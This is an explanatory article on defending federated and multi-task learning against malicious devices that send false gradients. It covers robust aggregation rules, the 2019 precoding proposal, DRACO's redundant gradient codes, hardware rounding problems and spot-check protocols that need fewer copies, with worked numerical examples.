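# Gradient precoding as a defence against malicious updates in federated and multi-task learning

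## Malicious updates and the proposal to precode gradients

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay on users' devices, such as phones or sensors. A central server keeps the model and sends copies to the devices. Each device (called a terminal here, but a worker or client in many papers) computes how its own data would change the model and sends back only that change. Google researchers proposed this method so that nobody would have to collect private data in one place, and the company tried it in its phone keyboard.

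The server cannot inspect the terminals' private data, so an attacker who controls one terminal can send a false update and spoil the model for everyone. Terminals usually send gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Gradient precoding, one proposed defence, is any encoding that a terminal applies to its gradients before sending them. A well-chosen encoding might let the server remove a false update or at least limit its effect. The proposal is one sentence in a 2019 survey, but researchers working on data centres, compression and radio have built encodings that could be used to implement it.

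### One round of training and one liar

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the standard round. The server broadcasts the current parameters w to all N terminals. Each terminal computes the gradient of the error on its own data and returns it. The server averages the N gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

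w ← w − η · (g₁ + … + g_N) / N

Here gⱼ is the gradient from terminal j and η is the step size. Then the next round begins.

The usual model of an attacker is the Byzantine terminal, named after a 1982 problem in distributed computing about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. Chen and colleagues assume that such terminals know all the data in the system, the programs that the other machines run and even the server's random draws. The terminals can collude and send any message or none, and the attacker can take over a different set of them each round. The attacker's only limit is that it cannot alter the data stored on the terminals. Few real attackers are this powerful, but a defence that holds against this one also holds against a broken phone or a less capable attacker.

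Averaging gives such an attacker complete control. Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained by five terminals. Four honest terminals compute gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, which average 1.1. An attacker who controls the fifth can make the server's average −10 by sending −54.4, which is five times the target minus the honest total of 4.4. The same calculation works for any other target. Adding honest terminals does not help, because the attacker only has to send a larger number.

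### Robust aggregation

Most defences change the averaging step and leave the terminals unchanged. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average and limits how far outlying messages can shift the result. Four such rules recur in the literature. Below, s is the number of malicious terminals.

- Krum scores each message by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the single message with the lowest score.
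- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. (With squared distances it would be the ordinary average.)
- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the s largest and s smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

On the five numbers above, Krum and both medians return 1.0 and the trimmed mean returns 0.93. All are close to the honest average of 1.1, and none would change if the attacker sent minus one million instead.

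They are close, however, only because the honest gradients were close to each other. Suppose the honest terminals hold very different data and compute −1.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 6.1. The average is still 1.1, but the median of the five messages is now 0.1. Its error has grown tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, exactly as the spread of the honest gradients has. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this dependence into a definition. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any N messages and any choice S of N − s of them,

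‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − m‖² ≤ κ · V

where m is the average of the messages in S and V is their average squared distance from m. The inequality has to hold for every such S because the server does not know which messages are honest. It needs s < N/2, since no rule can work once liars make up half the terminals.

The coefficient carries over directly to training. Let β² bound the spread V of the honest gradients at every setting of the parameters; this is the heterogeneity of the data. If the terminals send exact gradients, then after T rounds Allouah and colleagues guarantee a model at which the squared gradient of the honest terminals' average error is at most

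4κβ² + 4LΔ / T

where L measures how quickly the gradient can change and Δ is how far the starting error lies above its minimum. More rounds shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. Some of that floor is unavoidable: no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (s/N)·β². The rest depends on the rule. The table gives κ for the four rules, without their numerical constants, and works it out for ten terminals of which two are malicious. It abbreviates s/(N − 2s) as a.

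| Rule | κ, up to a constant | N = 10, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | (1 + a)² | 1.78 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + a)² | 1.78 |
| Krum | 1 + a | 1.33 |
| Trimmed mean | a(1 + a) | 0.44 |
| Lower limit for any rule | a | 0.33 |

The missing constants matter when comparing rows. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) treats this inequality as the accepted definition of robustness. It defines a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ that satisfies it, and bounds that coefficient with the constants left in. For ten terminals and two liars, its formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.0 and 7.8. MultiKrum, which averages the best-scoring messages instead of keeping one, has a coefficient between 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages eight. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum, but nobody had proved it robust before this paper.

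The damage therefore depends on κ, which is determined by the server's aggregation rule, and β², which is determined by the data. A better rule can lower only κ, but encoding the gradients at the terminals might change how far apart the honest terminals' messages are.

### What the 2019 survey proposed

*Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) sorted the defences of the time into four classes. The class based on aggregation rules consisted of Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean. The "model based" class contained a method that adds a penalty term to the training problem so that each terminal's message can take only a finite set of values. The detection class contained an algorithm that tracks each terminal's gradients over time and excludes any terminal that drifts past one of two thresholds.

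The remaining class, "preprocessing", is the one relevant to precoding, and it contains DRACO and Bulyan. DRACO is a coding scheme in which several terminals process the same data so that the server can correct false gradients. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a subset of the messages, then averages that subset coordinate by coordinate. Only DRACO is precoding, because it changes what the terminals compute and transmit. Bulyan's preprocessing happens entirely at the server, and terminals send the same plain gradients they would send to Krum. DRACO is also the only scheme in the survey's comparison that needs redundant copies of the data.

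The survey's own experiment tested neither scheme, so it provides no evidence about precoding. It compared the four aggregation rules on handwritten digits with ten terminals, two of them malicious. The malicious terminals sent either their gradients multiplied by −100 or random noise. Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean did about equally well against the reversed gradients, and the geometric median did best against the noise.

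The proposal appears near the end of the survey, among directions for future research. Multi-task learning trains several related models at once, often one per terminal, and Dong and colleagues ask how to secure it against Byzantine terminals. They require that the models be close to optimal despite the attack and that communication stay as low as possible. They suggest building on aggregation rules or on the penalty term, but concede that nobody knows how either approach would converge or how much communication it would need. They add that "introducing a precoding process for the update of gradients" can also secure multi-task learning.

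The proposal does not specify an encoder or decoder, how many malicious participants the system would tolerate, or what guarantees the models would have. It also does not mention DRACO, the obvious candidate, which appears a few pages earlier.

The word itself probably came from radio engineering, where precoding means weighting signals before they leave a set of antennas so that they arrive in usable form. In dblp's *Yanjie Dong*, a bibliography of papers under the lead author's name up to January 2026, "precoding" and "precoder" occur only in titles about radio networks. One of those papers, on small-cell networks, has the same four authors as the survey and dates from the same year. (The list may mix in namesakes, but the shared co-authors make that unlikely here.)

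### What became of the proposal

No later paper appears to have developed the sentence into a scheme, though someone may have done so under another name. The authors moved on to other topics.

All four of them wrote *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning Over Heterogeneous Datasets* (Dong, Giannakis and colleagues, 2020) with two others. It develops the survey's penalty idea. Each terminal keeps its own copy of the model, is penalised for differing from the server's copy, and uploads the gradient of that penalty. The aim is still a single model. The paper mentions multi-task learning only as suited to clusters of terminals with different models and unhelpful for a single-model problem. The penalty approach remains in use, and *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) cites the 2020 paper.

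One of Dong's later papers comes closer to precoding, but its encoding is meant to cope with noise and fading. In *Accelerating Wireless Federated Learning via Nesterov's Momentum and Distributed Principle Component Analysis* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each terminal scales its gradient to unit length and then multiplies it by the inverse of the radio channel before sending it, so that fading cancels out on the way to the server. The terminals train one common model. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), with Dong as corresponding author, returns to the problem of attackers but doesn't use an encoder. Terminals upload ordinary gradients, and the server applies a robust rule followed by momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one.

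Other groups have since worked towards the survey's goal of protecting several related models. In *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), terminals share part of a model and keep the rest personal. Both methods protect the shared part with robust aggregation, which the survey had listed ahead of precoding.

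### Assignment, encoder and decoder

Since the proposal left everything open, it helps to list what a complete scheme would have to specify. There are three parts.

The assignment determines which terminal processes which data. The training data is divided into M blocks, and each of the N terminals processes r of them per round. In ordinary federated learning, M = N and r = 1, because each terminal has only its own data. When M = N and the blocks are assigned evenly, r is also the number of terminals that process each block.

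The encoder is the function that a terminal applies to its r gradients to produce one message. It may add them up with chosen weights, round them, keep only their signs, or leave them unchanged.

The decoder is what the server does with the N messages to obtain an update. An average is a decoder, and so is Krum.

| Scheme | Assignment | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | Own data only | None | Average |
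| Krum, medians, trimmed mean | Own data only | None | Robust rule |
| 2020 penalty method | Own data only | Gradient of a bounded penalty | Sum |
| DRACO | Several terminals per block | Weighted sum of gradients | Error correction |

Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, treats robust rules, which Liu calls "gradient filters", and gradient coding as separate families. Robust rules change only the decoder, while gradient coding changes all three parts. A designer can combine them, for instance by giving terminals overlapping data and then applying a median.

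### A liar does not have to run the encoder

Chen and colleagues remark in passing that Byzantine machines "may not follow the codes", meaning the program. This is the central difficulty for precoding, because the encoder runs on the terminals and some of them belong to the attacker.

Suppose every terminal in the earlier example multiplies its gradient by three before sending it, and the server divides by three on receipt. The attacker, who knows the scheme, sends −163.2. The server decodes −54.4, and the average is −10 again. A more elaborate encoder would also fail as long as each terminal encodes only its own data and the server can decode each message separately, because the attacker can correctly encode any false gradient. Keeping the scheme secret does not help, since a Byzantine terminal knows the whole system. Digital signatures do not help either, because they prove who sent a message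 but not whether its gradient is true.

So an encoder justifies its overhead only through its effect on the honest messages or on the set of messages the server will accept. It can help in three ways.

Precoding can let the server check messages against each other. If two terminals process the same block with the same encoder, their messages should agree, so a disagreement shows that at least one is false. If three terminals process the block and only one is malicious, a majority vote also identifies the false message. The server can then recover the sum that honest terminals would have produced, whatever the spread of the data, which removes the floor of 4κβ².

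A result that strong requires some overlap of this kind. Liu recounts a theorem of Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya for models with a single parameter. When terminals' data have no known relation to each other, no algorithm can guarantee to minimise the average error of the honest terminals. It can only minimise some weighted average of their errors, in which at most N − 2s of them are guaranteed a non-negligible weight. With ten terminals, two of them malicious, that is six of the eight honest ones, so the data on the other two may count for almost nothing. Copying data between terminals creates the missing relation, but it multiplies the computation by r and moves data that federated learning was meant to leave in place.

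**Precoding can bring the honest messages closer together.** A robust rule's error scales with the spread of those messages, so a smaller spread gives the same rule a tighter error bound. The scattered gradients from the earlier example, −1.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 6.1, have an average squared distance of 9 from their mean. If each honest terminal instead processes three of the four blocks and sends the average, the messages become 2.1, 1.43, 1.43 and −0.57. Their mean is still 1.1, but the spread falls from 9 to 1. With the attacker still sending −54.4, the median's error drops from 1.0 to 0.33.

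An alternative to precoding needs no copies of the data. In Allouah and colleagues' method, the server replaces each message with the average of its N − s nearest neighbours before it applies a robust rule. They prove that this reduces the spread of the honest messages to the order of s/N of its former value without moving them too far from the true average. An encoder that pulls messages together by copying data therefore has to outperform this step, which adds no load on the terminals.

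**It can restrict what any terminal can send.** If each terminal sends only the sign of its gradient, one bit per parameter, the attacker can no longer send −54.4 and has one vote like every other terminal. In the first example, the vote is four to one for the correct direction. With the scattered gradients it is three to two, because one honest terminal's data give a gradient of the opposite sign, and a second attacker replacing any of the other three honest terminals would reverse the result. The restriction limits the size of a false gradient but not the number of attackers, and it also discards the size of the honest gradients.

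The server must also enforce the restriction. In the 2020 penalty method, an honest terminal's message can never exceed a fixed length, so Dong and colleagues argue that the harm depends on how many terminals are faulty, not on how extreme their models are. Their proof assumes this limit for every terminal, including faulty ones. But in the algorithm, each terminal computes the penalty gradient itself and uploads the result, so a Byzantine terminal could upload a vector of any length. The server can fix this by measuring each message and shortening any that is too long, but that check is part of the decoder. Without it, the bound covers only honest terminals.

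## Exact recovery from redundant gradients

Gradient coding is a form of precoding in which several terminals process the same data so that the server can recover the exact gradient sum. It was originally developed to handle slow machines.

### Coding against slow terminals

A server that averages gradients from every machine has to wait for the slowest one. Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Coding*, timed 50 cheap machines rented from Amazon and found that a few, which engineers call stragglers, had delays up to five times the typical length. The server could go ahead without the stragglers, but the same machines stayed slow for hours, so their data would be missing round after round.

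Tandon and colleagues instead gave each block of data to more than one terminal. In their smallest example, three terminals share three blocks with gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃. Each terminal processes two blocks and sends one weighted sum of their gradients.

| Terminal | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 | ½g₁ + g₂ |
| 2 | g₂ − g₃ |
| 3 | ½g₁ + g₃ |

Any two of these messages are enough to recover g₁ + g₂ + g₃. The server can add messages 1 and 3, subtract message 2 from twice message 1, or add message 2 to twice message 3. Nobody has to know in advance which terminal will be slow. Each terminal still uploads one vector, as without coding.

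Each block needs s + 1 copies for the system to tolerate any s stragglers, because with only s copies, all the terminals that hold a block might be slow at once and its gradient would be missing. Tandon and colleagues found two assignments that achieve this minimum, one that repeats whole tasks and one that shifts them cyclically.

The example stops working if a terminal sends a false message. Suppose the three gradients are 1, 2 and 3. The honest messages are 2.5, −1 and 3.5, and every pair decodes to 6. If terminal 3 sends 10 instead, the three pairs decode to 6, 12.5 and 19. The server can detect that a message is false but not which one, because each answer would be correct if the terminal outside that pair had sent it.

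### Why lies require 2s + 1 copies

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adapted gradient coding to Byzantine terminals. It proved that the server can recover the exact gradient sum, regardless of what s Byzantine terminals send, only if at least 2s + 1 terminals process each block.

The proof describes two cases in which the server receives identical messages but should output different sums. Suppose only terminals 1 to 2s process a certain block, and the block's true gradient is g in one case and g′ in the other. All other gradients are the same in both cases.

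- The true gradient is g. Terminals 1 to s are honest. Terminals s + 1 to 2s lie, and send what they would have sent if the gradient were g′.
- The true gradient is g′. Terminals s + 1 to 2s are honest. Terminals 1 to s lie, and send what they would have sent if the gradient were g.

In both cases, s messages fit g and s messages fit g′. The remaining terminals never process the block, so their messages are also the same in both cases. The correct sums differ by g′ − g, but the server cannot tell the cases apart. This holds for any encoder, so a better encoder cannot reduce the number of copies.

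Tolerating false messages requires more copies than tolerating delayed ones, because the server knows which messages are missing but not which are false. The extra s copies let it find the false ones. The proof assumes that the server must decode from a single set of messages, and schemes that start with s + 1 copies avoid the bound by dropping that assumption.

### The repetition code

The simpler of DRACO's two codes divides the terminals into groups of 2s + 1. Every terminal in a group processes the same blocks and sends the plain sum of their gradients. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the results.

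In this example, one of six terminals is malicious, so N = 6, s = 1 and each group has three members. The gradients of the six blocks are −1.9, 0.1, 0.1, 6.1, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Terminals | Blocks | Honest message |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −1.7 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 8.3 |

If terminal 5 sends −1,000,000, the server receives 8.3, −1,000,000 and 8.3 from the second group and keeps 8.3. The total is 6.6 and the average is 1.1, the same as if every terminal had sent its true value. These gradients are about as scattered as the earlier ones on which the median was off by 1.0, but here the scatter causes no error.

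Honest messages in a group are identical, so *DRACO* can find the majority message in one pass with the Boyer–Moore algorithm. The server keeps a candidate message and a counter that starts at zero. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next message becomes the candidate. Each message that equals the candidate raises the counter by one, and any other message lowers it by one. If more than half the messages are equal, the final candidate is the message they share.

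DRACO's encoding matrix shows that each group has 2s + 1 terminals, all with the same task. The paper's prose is easy to misread as giving 2s + 1 as the number of groups. For six terminals and s = 1, that would mean three groups of two, and a vote between two terminals can end in a tie. The confusion may come from Tandon and colleagues, who divide their terminals into s + 1 groups. But in their paper the terminals in a group together hold one full copy of the data, so they do different work.

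In the example, the guarantee covers only one malicious terminal, because an attacker who controls two terminals in the same group outvotes the third and determines the group's sum. The server would also recover the correct gradient if two malicious terminals were in different groups, but it can't rely on that.

### The cyclic code

Unlike the repetition code, DRACO's other code does not need N to be a multiple of 2s + 1. It belongs to the same family as the straggler codes in *Gradient Coding from Cyclic MDS Codes and Expander Graphs* (2017). Terminal 1 processes blocks 1 to 2s + 1, terminal 2 processes blocks 2 to 2s + 2, and so on, returning to block 1 after block N. The terminals may all have different tasks, so the server cannot use majority voting and has to detect false messages from inconsistencies among the messages it receives.

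Chen, Wang and colleagues build the weights from a Fourier matrix, whose entries are complex numbers evenly spaced on a circle. The construction is easier to follow in terms of polynomials:

1. Give each terminal j its own point xⱼ on the unit circle, with the N points evenly spaced.
2. For each block i, take the polynomial pᵢ that is zero at the points of the N − 2s − 1 terminals that do not process block i, and whose leading coefficient is 1.
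3. Terminal j multiplies the gradient of block i by pᵢ(xⱼ) and sends the sum over its blocks.

The weight is automatically zero for every block that the terminal does not hold. So terminal j's message is the value at xⱼ of one common polynomial,

P(x) = g₁p₁(x) + … + g_N p_N(x)

Each pᵢ has leading coefficient 1, so the leading coefficient of P is g₁ + … + g_N, the sum that the server wants.

P has degree N − 2s − 1, so any N − 2s of its values determine it. At least N − s of the N messages are true values of P. Any polynomial of that degree that fits N − s of the messages must agree with P at N − 2s or more points, so it must be P. The server can therefore identify P despite the false messages. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors caused by scratches on compact discs, work on the same principle.

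With four terminals, one of them malicious, P has degree 1, so it is a straight line. The points are 1, i, −1 and −i. In this example, the four blocks have gradients −1.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 6.1, which add up to 4.4.

| Terminal | Point | Blocks | Honest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | −1.6 + 2.0i |
| 2 | i | 2, 3, 4 | −6.0 + 6.4i |
| 3 | −1 | 3, 4, 1 | −10.4 + 2.0i |
| 4 | −i | 4, 1, 2 | −6.0 − 2.4i |

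All four messages lie on the line y = 4.4x − 6.0 + 2.0i, whose slope is the sum of the gradients. Now suppose that terminal 3 sends −50. The server computes two check values from the messages y₁ to y₄:

A = y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄

B = y₁ + iy₂ − y₃ − iy₄

A and B are both zero whenever the messages lie on a line. An error e from terminal j adds exⱼ² to A and exⱼ to B, so A / B is xⱼ, that terminal's point. Here A is −39.6 − 2.0i and B is 39.6 + 2.0i, so their ratio is −1, the point of terminal 3. The server drops terminal 3's message and computes the slope from two of the others. For example, terminals 2 and 4 give 8.8i / 2i = 4.4.

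With s malicious terminals there are 2s check values, and the server solves a small system of equations to find which terminals sent false messages. It then needs weights that combine the remaining messages into the sum of the gradients. These weights depend only on which terminals it has excluded, not on the gradients.

A real gradient has millions of entries, so locating the false messages separately for each entry would be slow. DRACO's server instead draws a random vector, takes its dot product with each message, and runs the checks on the resulting N numbers. A false message could escape detection only if its error vector were exactly perpendicular to the random vector, which has probability zero.

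That argument fails if the attacker knows the random vector before sending. The Byzantine model of Chen, Su and Xu lets the attacker see the server's random draws, so the attacker could choose an error perpendicular to the vector and go unnoticed. The server can prevent this by drawing the vector only after all the messages have arrived.

### What it cost in practice

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers and other networks on 45 rented machines, with one to five of them malicious. The attackers sent either their own gradient with its direction reversed or a constant vector. These attacks are crude, but that matters less than it would in a test of a robust rule, because the proof of exact recovery covers every attack.

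The most demanding test used five attackers and ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with roughly 60 million parameters. The 2018 timings, in seconds per round, were about as follows.

| | Geometric median | DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | 1.6 | 21 |
| Combining the messages | 212 | 8 |

Tolerating five attackers requires eleven copies of each block, so each terminal should work eleven times as long, but the measured increase was thirteenfold. DRACO made up for this at the server by avoiding the geometric median of 45 very long vectors, which takes many rounds of approximation. Terminal and server time together came to 29 seconds for DRACO and 214 seconds for the geometric median, about seven times as long.

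The totals leave out communication time, which redundancy barely affects. Each terminal sends one vector whether it has processed one block or eleven. The vector is the same size as an ordinary gradient in the repetition code, but its entries are complex in the cyclic code, so each takes two numbers unless the terminals also compress their messages.

DRACO's advantage came mostly from the slowness of the method it was compared with. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) presented faster versions of two other robust rules and measured their overhead without an attack. MultiKrum slowed training by 19 per cent and Bulyan by 43 per cent, compared with ordinary TensorFlow. The paper also reports that its system processed data faster and converged sooner than DRACO. However, neither rule recovers the exact sum, and the resulting error depends on the spread of the data.

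Damaskinos and colleagues also object to the principle of redundant computation. Terminals divide the work because computing gradients takes most of the computation in training. If several terminals compute the same gradient and the server keeps only one answer, most of that computation is wasted.

### How many attackers redundancy can cover

DRACO can tolerate at most (N − 1)/2 Byzantine terminals out of N. The number of Byzantine terminals, s, must be less than half the number of copies of each block, and a block can't have more copies than there are terminals, so 2s + 1 ≤ N. *DRACO* states this bound as a corollary. Dong and colleagues state the same condition in their 2019 survey, but they wrote that DRACO imposes no limit on the fraction of Byzantine terminals, and their comparison of schemes gives "N/A" for it.

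The survey's entry is understandable, since DRACO's guarantee is stated in terms of the number of copies rather than a fraction of terminals. A designer can cover one more attacker by adding two more copies, until every terminal processes all the data. No scheme of this kind works if half or more of the terminals are malicious, because they can behave exactly as honest terminals would with different data, and the server cannot tell which group is honest. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019), which aims at exact results with less computation, has the same limit.

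A system loses most of the benefit of using many machines long before it reaches that limit. In each round, N coded terminals process only as much distinct data as N/(2s + 1) uncoded terminals would in the same time. The figures for the 45 machines in DRACO's experiments are given below.

| Attackers covered | Copies of each block | Equivalent uncoded terminals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
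| 3 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.1 |
| 22 | 45 | 1 |

Adding terminals doesn't help if the attackers remain a fixed share of them. If one terminal in ten is malicious, N/(2s + 1) stays below five whether the system has 50 terminals or 50,000. The repetition code therefore suits a data centre where one or two machines may fail much better than an open network that anyone can join. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) likewise calls the requirement very restrictive when up to half the terminals may be Byzantine.

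### Rounding differences between machines

A majority vote relies on honest terminals with the same task sending identical messages. On real hardware their messages may differ, because computers round after nearly every arithmetic operation and the order of the operations can therefore change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is rounded away and the result is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01.

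A gradient involves very long sums, and machines may add the terms in different orders, which can change the last digits of the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) lists reasons why two types of graphics processor (GPU) differ. Their computing units differ in number and size, so they split up the work differently, and their memory caches affect which part finishes first. Training software has settings that make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. If every honest message in a group differs in its last digits, a vote that requires exact equality has no majority, and two colluding liars can form the largest matching group by sending identical messages.

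The simplest repair is to count two messages as equal if they are close enough. Konstantinidis and colleagues, whose own method also uses voting, found that honest gradients matched exactly when they used ordinary processors. On GPUs the gradients differed by less than 10⁻⁶. They therefore treated two gradients a and b as equal if

‖a − b‖ / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖) ≤ 10⁻⁵

No pair of honest gradients failed this test in any of the experiments. The subtlest attack tested produced differences at least five orders of magnitude larger.

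An attacker who knows the tolerance can still send a false gradient that just passes, but gains very little. In a group of 2s + 1 terminals, at least s + 1 are honest, so each honest message has at least s others within the tolerance. Suppose the server accepts any message that has at least s others within the tolerance. At most s of these s + 1 or more messages can come from attackers, so any accepted message is either honest or within the tolerance of an honest one. The recovered sum is no longer exact, but the error for each group is at most about one part in 100,000.

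Such small errors can still grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* notes that models trained separately on two types of GPU can reach similar accuracy but make very different predictions. In gradient coding, differences between terminals have less chance to build up because the server sends everyone the same parameters at the start of each round, so the terminals only have to agree on one gradient at a time. The final model may still differ from the one that attack-free training would have produced, so DRACO's guarantee of an identical model no longer holds when gradients only have to match within a tolerance.

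The evidence for a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is also narrow. Konstantinidis and colleagues used one type of rented GPU machine and simulated most of their clusters on a single computer. A group of different phones might need a looser tolerance, which would let an attacker make larger changes without being detected. The test is least reliable when large gradients from individual examples nearly cancel, because the rounding error depends on the size of those gradients, while the test divides by the size of their sum.

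The alternative is to make all machines round in the same way. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations on every type of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Gensyn has used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can recompute any training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, including the ARM type found in most phones, and get the same result to the last bit. Exact voting among mixed terminals is therefore now technically possible.

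Fixing the order of addition does not remove every difference between machines. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes all other hardware do the same. Different machines also produce different random numbers from the same seed, which would be a problem for terminals in a voting group if they chose training examples at random. Donaghy and colleagues solve this by computing each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

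All this makes training slower. On six machines with eight GPUs each, Gensyn's system processed data at about a fifth of the speed of optimised software. On one machine the slowdown was 6.8-fold, and it was 12-fold without the low-precision arithmetic that Gensyn used to save time. Redundancy multiplies the slowdown, so with three copies of each block, a sevenfold slowdown would make a round take about twenty times as much computing time as in ordinary training. Allowing a tolerance instead adds almost no computing time, so exact arithmetic makes sense only for users who need to reproduce the model bit for bit.

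*Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the GPU's software unchanged and reproduces the results of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched them bit for bit in multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The method requires the type of GPU that did the original work to be known. It could let a server that has the data check a disputed message by recomputing it, but it would not make two different GPUs agree in a vote.

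Rounding is harder to deal with in the cyclic code. The check values are never exactly zero, even when every terminal is honest, so the server has to choose a threshold below which it ignores them. If an error is only slightly above the threshold, rounding noise may cause the server to identify an honest terminal as the malicious one. Reconstructing the sum from the remaining messages can also magnify small errors, particularly when the excluded terminals are next to each other on the circle. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on each message therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is equally accurate. For terminals with mixed hardware, the repetition code is the safer choice, provided that the server can arrange them in groups of 2s + 1.

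## Using fewer copies through spot checks or encoded data

DRACO needs 2s + 1 copies of each block because its server must decode from one set of messages, with no other information about the gradients. A server that can send follow-up queries and compute a few gradients itself needs only s + 1. For some simple models, mixing the data before training reduces the redundant computation much further, because each computation then serves many blocks at once.

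### A game with two liars

If s + 1 terminals process the same data, at least one of them is honest, so their messages are correct if they all agree. If they disagree, the server knows that at least one message is false but not which. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) have the server resolve the disagreement by computing a few gradients itself. They explain the method through a game.

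Alice, Bob and Carol agree on eight numbers and seal them in numbered envelopes. Two of the three are liars. Dan doesn't know which two, and he has to find the sum of the numbers. He can ask questions and open envelopes, but he wants to open as few as possible.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 27. Carol tells the truth, Alice pretends that the sixth number is 9, and Bob pretends that the second is 1. Dan asks each player for the total and for the sum of the first four numbers. Alice gives a total of 34, Bob gives 25 and Carol gives 27. Dan picks two players who disagree, say Alice and Carol, and narrows down where they differ.

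| | Alice | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 34 | 27 |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Numbers 5 to 8, by subtraction | 24 | 17 |
| Numbers 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Number 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Number 6, by subtraction | 9 | 2 |

Dan opens envelope 6, finds a 2 and dismisses Alice. He repeats the procedure with Bob and Carol and opens envelope 2, which contains a 3, so Bob lied as well and Carol's total of 27 is correct. Dan has opened two envelopes and asked 14 questions, whereas asking every player for every number would have taken 24.

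A liar who reports a false total can't avoid being caught by answering later questions truthfully. The liar's numbers must still add up to the false total, so at least one of them must be false, and the truthful answers only determine which one. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The liar claims a total of 2 instead of 10, then correctly answers that the first two numbers add up to 3 and that the third is 3. The liar's fourth number then has to be −4 instead of 4.

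One envelope would not have been enough for Dan. After opening envelope 6, he knows that Alice lied, but Bob and Carol still disagree about number 2, and either of them could be the honest player.

### Halving a disputed gradient sum

In training, the envelopes are the gradients of individual training samples, and opening one means the server computes that gradient itself. Terminals work in groups, as in DRACO's repetition code, and each sends the sum of its gradients. If two messages in a group differ, the server picks one entry where they differ and runs the halving on that entry alone. For each half, one terminal sends a single number and the other replies with one bit to accept or reject it. Each contest removes at least one liar and never an honest terminal, so after at most s contests the remaining terminals agree on the correct sum.

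With five malicious terminals and groups that each process 1,024 samples, the server needs 6 copies of each sample, while DRACO needs 11. Each contest between two terminals takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 samples to one. Each halving takes two rounds of messages and a final vote adds one more, so a contest lasts up to 21 rounds and five contests last up to 105. With 16-bit values, the two terminals in a contest send at most 10 × (16 + 1) = 170 bits. Over five contests, all terminals together send at most 860 bits, including ten voting bits, compared with 16 million bits for a gradient with a million 16-bit entries.

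Hofmeister and colleagues also prove a lower limit on this traffic. The terminals have to tell the server which five of the 1,024 gradients are in dispute, and there are enough possible sets of five that this takes about 43 bits. Their protocol uses 860 bits, 20 times as much, but that is already so little that a better protocol would hardly matter.

Extra copies reduce the server's work. Suppose each sample has s + u copies, so that every group contains at least u honest terminals. The server can then reject any answer that fewer than u terminals support. A false answer survives only if a bloc of at least u liars gives it, and each gradient that the server computes exposes a whole bloc, so the server needs at most ⌊s/u⌋ computations (s/u rounded down). No scheme with the same grouping can guarantee fewer, because the liars can split into ⌊s/u⌋ blocs that each dispute a different gradient.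 For five liars and 1,024 samples per group, the worst cases are as follows.

| Copies of each sample | Gradients computed by the server | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 105 |
| 7 | 2 | 84 |
| 8 | 1 | 63 |
| 9 | 1 | 42 |
| 10 | 1 | 21 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The server does very little of the work. In one of Hofmeister and colleagues' settings, with ten malicious terminals, each terminal computes 10,000 gradients and the server computes at most ten. The group shrinks from 21 terminals to 11, which cuts total traffic to the server by 48 per cent.

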